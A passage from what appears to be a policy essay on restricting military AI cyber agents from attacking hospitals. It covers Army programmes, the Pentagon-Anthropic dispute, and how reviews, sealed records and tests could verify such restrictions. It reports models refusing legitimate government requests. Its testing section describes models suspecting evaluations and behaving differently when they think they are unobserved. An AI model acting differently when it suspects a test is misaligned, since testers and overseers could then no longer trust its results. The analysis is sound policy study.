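Eubank also expects the limits to loosen. The command studies what human operators have learned, writes guardrails from it, and then asks how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". These guardrails concern cybersecurity, and Eubank did not mention protected targets. Applying the same method to a target restriction would be risky, because the board can see when an agent breaks something in the Army's own network but may never hear that an agent has cut off a clinic abroad. The restriction could therefore be loosened because harm went unreported.

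### The ECHOTRIBBLE programme

Army Cyber Command is also seeking an agent for attack. Drawing on public records, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* that companies submitted 65 proposals for the programme and that officials chose one on 8 October. The officials planned to have a prototype by about 23 November. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in networks with no connection to the internet.

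According to documents that Biddle obtained, the programme focuses mainly on offensive missions. The agent would find and "neutralize" targets, which could mean deleting them or disabling them permanently or temporarily. Some states don't count temporary disabling as an "attack", so the legal definition of that word could determine which rules apply to much of what the agent does.

The demand for minimal oversight seems to conflict with what Novotny and Eubank said, though they may have been describing current practice, while ECHOTRIBBLE is a plan for the future. An operator could hardly supervise an agent in real time inside an isolated network, so any restriction would have to be built into the agent. The agent also couldn't download a newer no-strike list. In one example from the Army's slides, the software copies itself to other devices, and every copy would need the restriction too.

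It is unclear whether the Army plans such a restriction. The command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". Krueger has a cause to promote, but the accidents in 2026 show that agents sometimes attack systems nobody meant them to.

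These statements are a poor guide to what other states do. Britain, Israel, Russia and China have taken legal positions on the rules, but a state's software may be stricter or looser than its legal position.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the best-documented dispute over limits on military AI, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute did not concern hospitals or other protected targets. Anthropic's policy for military users already permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

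US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. In a strategy memo from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon; 2026), he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

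On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. He had argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

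On 3 March, Hegseth formalized the designation, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems to guard against threats such as sabotage. The next morning, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about the contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend one designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during an active war.

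Anthropic won the other case on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the procurement law. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

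On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon in case No. 26-1049, over its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes their reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the Pentagon acted against it only when the negotiations failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the law did not authorise the designation.

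The two rulings concern different laws, so the August decision did not protect Anthropic from exclusion under the other law. On 13 October, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

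### A supplier's limits and a state's own

Anthropic's two limits existed only in a contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. A contract clause against attacking hospitals would have the same weakness, because the supplier would have to trust its customer to obey it.

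A trained refusal is harder for a customer to ignore, and this worried the D.C. Circuit. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It also took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

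Lin's ruling describes a much milder incident. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This shows that general safety training can obstruct legitimate government work, but not that a refusal has ever made a military operation fail.

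The "any lawful use" policy does not require the Pentagon to remove a restriction that protects hospitals. Wiping a hospital's patient records is unlawful, so a restriction that blocked only unlawful attacks would not stop the Pentagon from doing anything it is entitled to do. Real restrictions are less precise and will also block some lawful attacks, so it matters who decides what is lawful. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, but an army that built the same restriction itself would keep that power.

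The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a similar argument about suppliers. The institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, says that a company able to withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. That risk is a good reason for an army to control its own restrictions, but it doesn't justify having none.

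A supplier's bargaining power depends on how easily the state can replace it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Yet by April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. A company with an unusually capable model may keep some influence over how a state uses that model, at least until a competitor catches up.

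Cyber Command is preparing to make it easy to switch AI suppliers. Novotny wants systems in which operators can swap one model for another, including open models made in China. If hospitals are protected only by one model's trained refusals, that protection is lost when an operator chooses a different model, but a filter in the surrounding software would stay in place.

Changing models frequently also makes testing more expensive. Hegseth's memo calls for adopting the newest models within 30 days of their public release. An unchanged filter may work differently with a new model, so an army that changed models every month would have to repeat its test on some 300 protected systems each time.

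The memo also requires officials to remove obstacles to rapid use in areas including testing and certification. A new board may waive requirements that do not come from statute. It could not cancel the laws of war, but it might be able to waive an internal rule that required agents to stay well away from hospital networks or undergo a longer test. Such a rule would be harder to remove if Congress wrote it into law.

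### Reasons to remove a restriction

False refusals are the drawback that commanders notice first. In tests, some commercial models refused to answer nearly all of a set of questions that soldiers might legitimately ask. Those refusals come from general safety training. An army could remove them and keep a separate filter that refuses attacks on hospitals, but there is a risk that it would remove both.

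Speed also matters to the Army, but it is a better argument against asking a person to approve every step than against a target restriction. An automated check for an emblem or a listed address takes little time, and an army usually chooses when to attack an enemy's supply network. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days the work that took an analytics support officer six months, which would make it about 90 times faster. If human checks doubled the agent's time, it would still be about 45 times faster. But Eubank's example concerned analysis, and an agent fighting an intruder may have only seconds.

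An enemy might exploit a restriction on patient records by storing its supply schedules beside them. Additional Protocol I forbids armies from using medical units as shields, but one side's violation does not release the other from its duties to civilians. The attacker would sometimes have to give up a lawful target, or delete only the schedules.

An enemy will find it harder to exploit the agent's restrictions if it doesn't know exactly where the agent stops. An army could keep the details secret, although an enemy may guess them if the army publicly promises to respect hospitals. The agent could also stop and refer shared servers to a person, who might find a way to attack only the military part. Finding military and hospital data on one server doesn't prove that the enemy put them together deliberately, because both customers may have rented space from the same company.

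Officials also point to their rivals. Army leaders have argued that adversaries already use AI against the United States and that the technology is too powerful to set aside. That argument supports building agents, but not letting them attack hospitals. If an enemy's agents have no restriction, a state does nothing to protect its own patients by removing the restriction from its agents. Attacking the enemy's hospitals in revenge would also be illegal, since the First Geneva Convention forbids reprisals against the medical buildings and equipment it protects.

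Doubt about whether rivals will show restraint matters more where the law leaves a choice. A substation that supplies both an airbase and a city may be a lawful target, and an army that spares it gives up a military advantage. A commander who thinks the enemy would attack such a substation may see no reason to spare one.

### Reasons to keep a restriction

A commander who launches an agent remains legally responsible for the attack, and a tested restriction helps show that the commander took feasible precautions. Foreign prosecution is a weak threat, however. For example, an American court can try the Russian officers charged over NotPetya only if they are taken into US custody.

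Pressure at home may be stronger, although by late November the Pentagon had not released its Minab findings despite demands from members of Congress. A restriction can also create evidence against the people who override it. If an agent records that it recognised a hospital and that an officer told it to continue, a prosecutor could use the record. That could make officers more careful, or armies reluctant to keep such records.

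Allies are another reason for restraint. A NATO member bound by Additional Protocol I's strict rule on dams might refuse to share intelligence or network access with an American agent built to looser standards. This seems plausible, but there is little public evidence that allies have set such conditions for cyber operations.

WannaCry shows how one state's cyber tools can harm an ally. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in May 2017 that the worm used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency. It disrupted hospitals in England and harmed patients, but the alliance between the two countries survived, so the political damage was limited.

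A target restriction in the original American tools might not have helped, because thieves can remove a stolen tool's restrictions, including an AI model's trained refusals. Armies therefore have to secure the agent itself against theft.

Restrictions are more useful against accidental spread, as the contrast between Stuxnet and NotPetya shows. The Russian oil company Rosneft reported an attack on its servers the day NotPetya struck, and press reports linked the attack to the same software. If an agent can copy itself between devices, as in the Army's slides for ECHOTRIBBLE, its owner's hospitals may need the restriction as much as the enemy's do.

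A state might also keep restrictions to avoid escalation. If an agent shuts down a hospital during a crisis, the other side may not believe it was an accident. Past cases suggest that such harm does not automatically lead to war. NotPetya and the Viasat attack affected countries outside Ukraine, and none of them responded with armed force. But these are only two cases, and the known harm to patients was limited. A government might react differently if many people died.

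### A two-state example

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, both have cyber agents that are restricted from attacking any system a hospital depends on, even when the attack would be lawful. A state that removed this restriction would gain targets worth 3 points a month to it, but would also cause one extra serious hospital outage in the other state every ten months. The other state would lose 100 points in each outage, an average of 10 points a month.

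The table shows the monthly result for A, followed by the result for B. All the numbers are invented.

| | B keeps its restriction | B removes its restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its restriction | 0, 0 | −10, +3 |
| A removes its restriction | +3, −10 | −7, −7 |

A and B are each 3 points better off that month if they remove their own restriction, whatever the other does. But if both remove their restrictions, each ends up with −7 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

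Reciprocity can solve the problem if each state can see what the other has done. Suppose B responds to A removing its restriction by lifting its own for a month. A would gain 3 points and then lose 10, so it does better to keep its restriction. B's response would be lawful as long as its agents attacked only lawful targets, because both restrictions go beyond what the law requires.

Now suppose B cannot see A's restriction and can only watch its own hospitals. They already suffer a serious outage in 20% of months, because of criminals, accidents and targets that A's agent fails to recognise. If A removes its restriction, the figure rises to 30%. B can't tell what caused any particular outage. If B initially thought A was equally likely to have kept or removed its restriction, a month with an outage would raise B's estimate of the chance that A had removed it only from 50% to 60%.

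Retaliating after every outage would barely help B deter A. Removing the restriction raises A's risk of facing retaliation by only 10 percentage points, so A would lose 1 point on average from the added retaliation but gain 3 from the removal. B would also punish A in one month out of five even if A had done nothing wrong. A would then see more outages in its own hospitals and might retaliate in turn. Reciprocity could therefore make both states worse off, even though both started with a restriction.

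A may still keep its restriction for its own reasons. Removing it could bring legal trouble, objections from allies, or an agent that spreads to A's own hospitals. A does better to keep the restriction if

*c* + *d* × *h* > *g*

where *c* is the average cost of these problems, *d* is the increase in the chance that B retaliates, *h* is the harm from retaliation, and *g* is the military gain from removing the restriction. Here *d* is 0.1, *h* is 10 and *g* is 3, so A keeps the restriction if *c* is more than 2. If *c* is more than 3, A keeps it even if B could never detect a removal.

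The same rule applies if B has no cyber agents and no other way to retaliate. In that case *h* is zero, and A spares B's hospitals only if it has its own reasons to. Many wars are between sides of very unequal strength, so this may be common.

The gain *g* depends on what the restriction covers. Attacking a server that holds only patient records brings almost no legitimate military advantage, so even a small *c* is enough to protect it. Attacking a substation that supplies an airbase may bring a large advantage. States should therefore find it easier to keep a narrow restriction for clearly protected systems than a broad one that also covers shared infrastructure. The American record fits this pattern. Novotny named hospitals and schools, while the United States opposed the Protocol's rule on dams partly to keep the option of attacking power stations.

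The people who decide may also misjudge *g* and *c*. A commander sees *g* every time an agent declines a useful target, but much of *c* falls on other people, such as diplomats who have to calm an ally, or arrives years later in an investigation. A commander who decides alone is therefore likely to remove restrictions that the state as a whole would be better off keeping. The board that decides what Army Cyber Command's agents may do unsupervised is part of the command. To take all of *c* into account, a government could give its foreign ministry, or lawyers outside the command, a say before anyone loosens a restriction.

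## Whether anyone could verify that a restriction is in place

Reciprocity can deter a state from removing its restriction only if other states can find out that it has done so. They would need to confirm, without learning its army's secrets, that the restriction works and that it is in the version of the agent the army uses. The army can confirm both by testing its own agent and controlling which version it launches, but no published method lets a foreign government confirm either for a cyber agent.

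### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon and does not have to publish the result. The review must cover the weapon's normal and expected use, but not every possible misuse.

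Lawyers disagree about whether customary law also requires states outside the Protocol to review weapons. The ICRC argues that all states must take feasible measures against unlawful weapons, because all have promised to ensure respect for international humanitarian law. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and a 2011 US Air Force instruction required legal reviews of cyber capabilities too.

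The dispute over the word "attack" also affects these reviews. Some lawyers treat a cyber agent as a weapon only if its makers or users intend it for attacks in the Protocol's sense. A state that counts only physical harm as an attack might then decide that an agent that just switches systems off is not a weapon, though it might still have to review the agent as a "means or method of warfare".

The lawyers Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland published a nine-step review process for autonomous cyber capabilities in 2021, building on an ICRC guide. Reviewers first examine how predictable and reliable the code is, how far it adapts, what safeguards it has, and how it interacts with its operators and surroundings. They then establish the agent's expected use and decide whether the agent is a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Next they compare that use with the specific bans and general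 rules of IHL. If no existing rule covers the case, they turn to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. They also consider other law, such as neutrality, human rights and domestic law, before giving their conclusion and legal advice.

For an agent sent against an enemy's supply network, reviewers would examine the target restriction in the technical step, asking how the agent recognises a hospital and how often it fails to recognise one. The step on expected use is just as important, because a restriction that works on an isolated military network may fail at a commercial hosting company. Reviewers could approve the agent for the isolated network only.

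Lewis proposes sixteen properties for reviewers of military AI to consider, including whether investigators could later reconstruct what the system did. Coco and Dias want impartial experts involved, which would add some outside scrutiny.

Only a few states have publicly reviewed cyber capabilities, and Nayak and colleagues write that none has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Some may have done so in secret, but an outsider can't tell a state that reviews its agents thoroughly in private from one that doesn't review them at all.

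Nayak and colleagues propose that parties to the Protocol deposit their review findings with the ICRC within 90 days of an agent becoming ready for use. The review panel would include at least one independent expert on AI governance and one IHL specialist. A deposit would prove that a review took place and what it concluded, but not that the army still used the reviewed version. An agent could also be in action for almost three months before the ICRC received the findings. The United States would not be bound, since it is not a party.

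In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, as well as the ordinary legal review. The January 2023 version excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so a cyber agent would need the legal review but not the senior approval. The exclusion appears to remain in force, since a draft of *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) dated 3 November 2026 still uses the US definition from that version.

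### Changes after the review

An agent's behaviour depends on its AI model, the software around the model, the list of protected systems and its mission instructions. A change to any of these can defeat a restriction that reviewers approved. An outdated list can do as much harm as a deleted filter if it omits a hospital's new server.

Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, states should review any later modification that significantly changes how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it is likely to have. States should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning.

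The draft doesn't define "significant". Replacing the AI model would surely qualify, but a weekly update to the no-strike list might not, even though the list determines which hospitals the agent spares. Reviewers could approve the procedure for updating the list and require every new version of the agent to pass the same tests.

Lundgren and Wood think that systems able to learn in real time and alter their own program almost certainly can't undergo the testing and verification that weapons need. An army can avoid much of this problem by freezing the model during a mission. But a frozen model's behavior still depends on what it has already read and done, as when Claude Mythos 5's own reasoning led it to conclude that the real internet was simulated. A reviewer who confirms that nobody has altered the model may therefore still not know how it will behave after six hours in an enemy's network.

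An army can at least make sure that it launches the version of an agent it reviewed. It can compute a hash of each file, which is a short string of characters that changes if the file changes at all. The launch system could then refuse to run any agent whose hashes don't match the approved ones. This check is quick, and it is reliable if the hashes cover the filters and the list of protected targets as well as the model. But a matching hash shows only that the files are the same as the approved ones, so an agent whose restriction misses half the hospitals would still pass if that version had been approved.

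### Why a passed test may not predict use

In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results may not predict what it will do in a war.

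Suppose an agent misses 1% of protected systems when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time in the laboratory, testers will measure a miss rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects a test only 20% of the time on real missions, it will miss about 8% of the protected systems it encounters. These miss rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Tests could also overstate how often an agent would attack protected targets. In the accidents of 2026, some models behaved worse because they mistook real systems for fake ones. An agent with that tendency might attack more hospitals in a simulation than in a war. Testers therefore can't just add a safety margin to their results, because they don't know whether the results overstate or understate the risk.

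Testers could compare the runs in which the agent suspects a test with those in which it doesn't. But if the agent is unsuspecting in only 4% of runs, 300 encounters with protected systems would include about 12 from those runs. Even if it spared all 12 systems, it might still attack as many as 22% of the protected systems it encounters when unsuspecting. Testers would need about 7,500 encounters to get 300 from unsuspecting runs. An automated laboratory could manage that, but an agent doesn't always write down its suspicions, so some of the 300 would come from runs in which it did suspect a test.

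### Why cyber weapons resist inspection

Inspectors can count missiles because each one takes up space and is hard to replace, but software takes up no physical space and is easy to replace. In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that states have no such treaties because they struggle to measure one another's strength in cyberspace, predict what a cyber weapon will do, and monitor and enforce an agreement.

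In *Verification in Cyberspace* (2019), Thomas Reinhold and Christian Reuter, computer scientists who study arms control, also conclude that verification techniques designed for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work poorly for software. The two researchers look instead for things that inspectors could measure, such as a facility's power supply, cooling and network capacity. These measurements might reveal that a state had built a large cyber facility, but not what software it ran, let alone whether that software spared hospitals.

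Secrecy makes inspection harder still. A cyber agent may depend on weaknesses that the enemy hasn't found and could repair once inspectors have seen them, whereas a missile works just as well after a foreign inspection. Inspectors would also learn exactly which systems the agent refuses to attack, and this could help an enemy hide military data on them.

Much of the work on cyber arms control concerns limits on the weapons themselves, which require inspectors to look for things a state denies having. With a target restriction, the state admits that it has an agent and wants to show that the agent refuses protected targets, so it has more reason to cooperate. But it could show inspectors a restricted copy and use an unrestricted one, which could be stored on the same disk.

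### Sealed records

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to verify a ban on autonomous weapons that would avoid some of these difficulties. Each state would record every use of force, with evidence that a human had made the decision, and would keep the record secret but seal it with a hash. If an attack later aroused suspicion, a treaty organisation could ask for that record and check it against the hash.

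The same method could cover a target restriction. For each system it considered, a cyber agent would log what it found, which version of the restriction was running, which list it consulted and what it decided. The army would send the treaty organisation only a hash of each entry. If a hospital later lost its patient records, the army could reveal the relevant entry and keep the rest of the operation secret.

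A matching hash would prove that nobody had changed the record since the army sealed it, but not that the record was accurate or that the army had sealed one for every mission. If the army used an unrestricted copy of the agent that kept no records, the organisation would have nothing to inspect. It could detect the missing records only if it knew that an attack had happened and which state was responsible, and victims of cyber operations often don't know who attacked them.

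The record could also be altered before its hashes are sent, because an agent in a network with no internet connection may be unable to send them for days. Random checks might deter cheating, but every record the organisation opened would expose a real operation, so states would probably agree to open very few.

### Checks on chips and sealed tests

Research on verifying AI agreements has focused on the computers that run AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI development and use involving thousands of high-end chips. It identifies six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues caution that many of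 the technologies don't exist yet or still need serious testing.

A security feature in a chip could use remote attestation to show what software the chip has loaded. The chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. An inspector with the matching public key can then confirm that an approved version ran on that chip. This would be stronger evidence than an army's own word, but only for chips the inspector knows about.

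Monitoring chips is a seriously limited way to verify restrictions on cyber agents, because they don't need thousands of chips. If the AI model stays in an army's data centre and sends its instructions from there, monitoring devices might cover it. If the agent carries a small model into an isolated network, as some future military agents might, it may never run on a monitored chip. Whistleblowers could reveal a hidden, unrestricted version that no device would detect, but only in countries where people dare to report one.

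Nuclear arms control offers a model for testing an object without revealing its design. Britain and Norway developed a device called an information barrier, which takes radiation measurements from an object such as a warhead and shows inspectors only a red or green light. A similar test for cyber agents would use a sealed computer that two states had both examined. One state would load its agent, the other would supply a simulated network containing hospitals, and the computer would report only how many hospitals the agent attacked.

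Testing a loaded copy of the agent on a network would prove how that copy performed there, without showing inspectors the code. It would not prove that the army used the same copy in the field, so the states would also need attestation or sealed records to link the tested copy to the deployed one. The agent might also recognise the test. Each state would also need to be convinced that the other hadn't tampered with the computer, which took Britain and Norway years of joint work on a much simpler device.

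### What people asked the agent to do

Even a perfect record of the software would not show how much the commander left it to decide. Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, call this the granularity of the goal and divide it into five levels. The examples here adapt theirs to an attack on a supply network.

| Level | What the person fixes | What the agent chooses | Example |
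|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing | Follow a prepared plan to disable the schedules on a named server |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The technique | Disable those schedules using a given type of method |
| 3 | Target | The method | Disable the schedules on the named server |
| 4 | A group of possible targets | Targets within the group, and methods | Disrupt fuel supplies at a named base |
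| 5 | An objective | Targets, methods and steps | Disrupt the enemy's fuel supplies |

Saito and colleagues focused on civilian hackers. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the usual legal test assumes that people, not software, make the decisions that lead to harm. The test no longer works properly at level 5 because the agent makes most of those decisions after the civilian has stopped being involved.

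Saito and colleagues found that existing technical tools for governing AI don't record a deployment's level. Capability tests measure what a model can do, watermarks link a text or image to the model that made it, and access controls show who used a system and how much computing power they used. The researchers suggest that companies hosting agents log each deployment's level alongside the model and the customer.

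The level shows how much the army relied on a target restriction. Up to level 3, someone can investigate the named server before launch, although they may still overlook a hospital's records on it. At levels 4 and 5, the agent chooses servers that nobody has examined, and the restriction may be the hospital's only protection. Knowing the level would not prove that the restriction was switched on or that it worked. The level also doesn't include any approvals that people gave during the mission.

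Saito and colleagues acknowledge that their log would not cover agents that people run on their own computers, which is how an army would probably run them. Hosting companies have little commercial reason to keep such logs and might face legal liability if they did. Current logs also lack the cryptographic protection needed to show that nobody has changed them. An army could solve part of this by including the original instructions in a sealed record.

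### The UN talks

One of two UN processes that could take up these proposals is the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on the security of information and communications technologies, which held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It covers cyber operations, but verification is not among its subjects, which Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* lists as threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity development. The norms it inherited from an earlier UN working group are voluntary and non-binding, according to IISD, which reports on international negotiations.

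Delegates discussed AI in July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises concerns that AI automates the search for weaknesses, speeds up malicious operations and helps attackers with few resources. Delegates also wanted to avoid duplicating talks on AI elsewhere in the UN. That could mean neither set of talks properly addresses autonomous cyber agents, since there has been little discussion of cyber operations in the talks on autonomous weapons.

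A new group led by Australia and Egypt will examine emerging threats to critical infrastructure. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first meetings of the forum's thematic groups for 7 to 11 December 2026, so they had produced no results by early December. The forum also has a directory of contacts in each government. If a hospital lost its records, its government could use the directory to ask a suspected attacker for an explanation, but would have no way to check the answer. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* lists cooperation, transparency and communication as the European Union's priorities, which are similarly modest.

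The other process takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade. UNIDIR's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (2017) described the overlap between these weapons and cyber operations. Yet Digital Watch's *AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, a diplomat who once chaired the expert group, thought the group had not adequately addressed autonomy in cyber weapons. The December 2025 draft does not mention cyber operations. UNODA described the scenarios in UNIDIR's 2026 manual for delegates as covering air, land and sea.

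On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. According to Lundgren and Wood, the agreed definition covers systems that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in, "in a way that results in loss of life".

An agent that can open the gates of a dam might meet that definition, while one that can only delete supply schedules probably wouldn't. Lundgren and Wood consider the wording far too broad, because a weapon built to destroy equipment can also kill people with falling debris. By the same reasoning, the definition could include an agent able to shut down a hospital. But governments haven't said whether software alone counts as a weapon system, so it's unclear whether the definition covers purely cyber agents.

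Parts of the December draft may have been cut. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's chair told the same meeting that the report still included measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life.

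The convention's members met in November to decide what to do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the final night. Most states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, but by about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

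The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the rules on autonomous weapons, and states will then decide whether they should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Four months earlier, however, Russia had pressed for binding agreements in the cyber forum, as NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports. Russia therefore seems to object to these particular rules, not to treaties in general.

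These talks are unlikely to produce foreign inspection of cyber agents. Russia told the September meeting that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control over their weapons, and the consensus rule lets any member block a proposal. Even the December draft only encouraged states to share their weapons review practices voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets.
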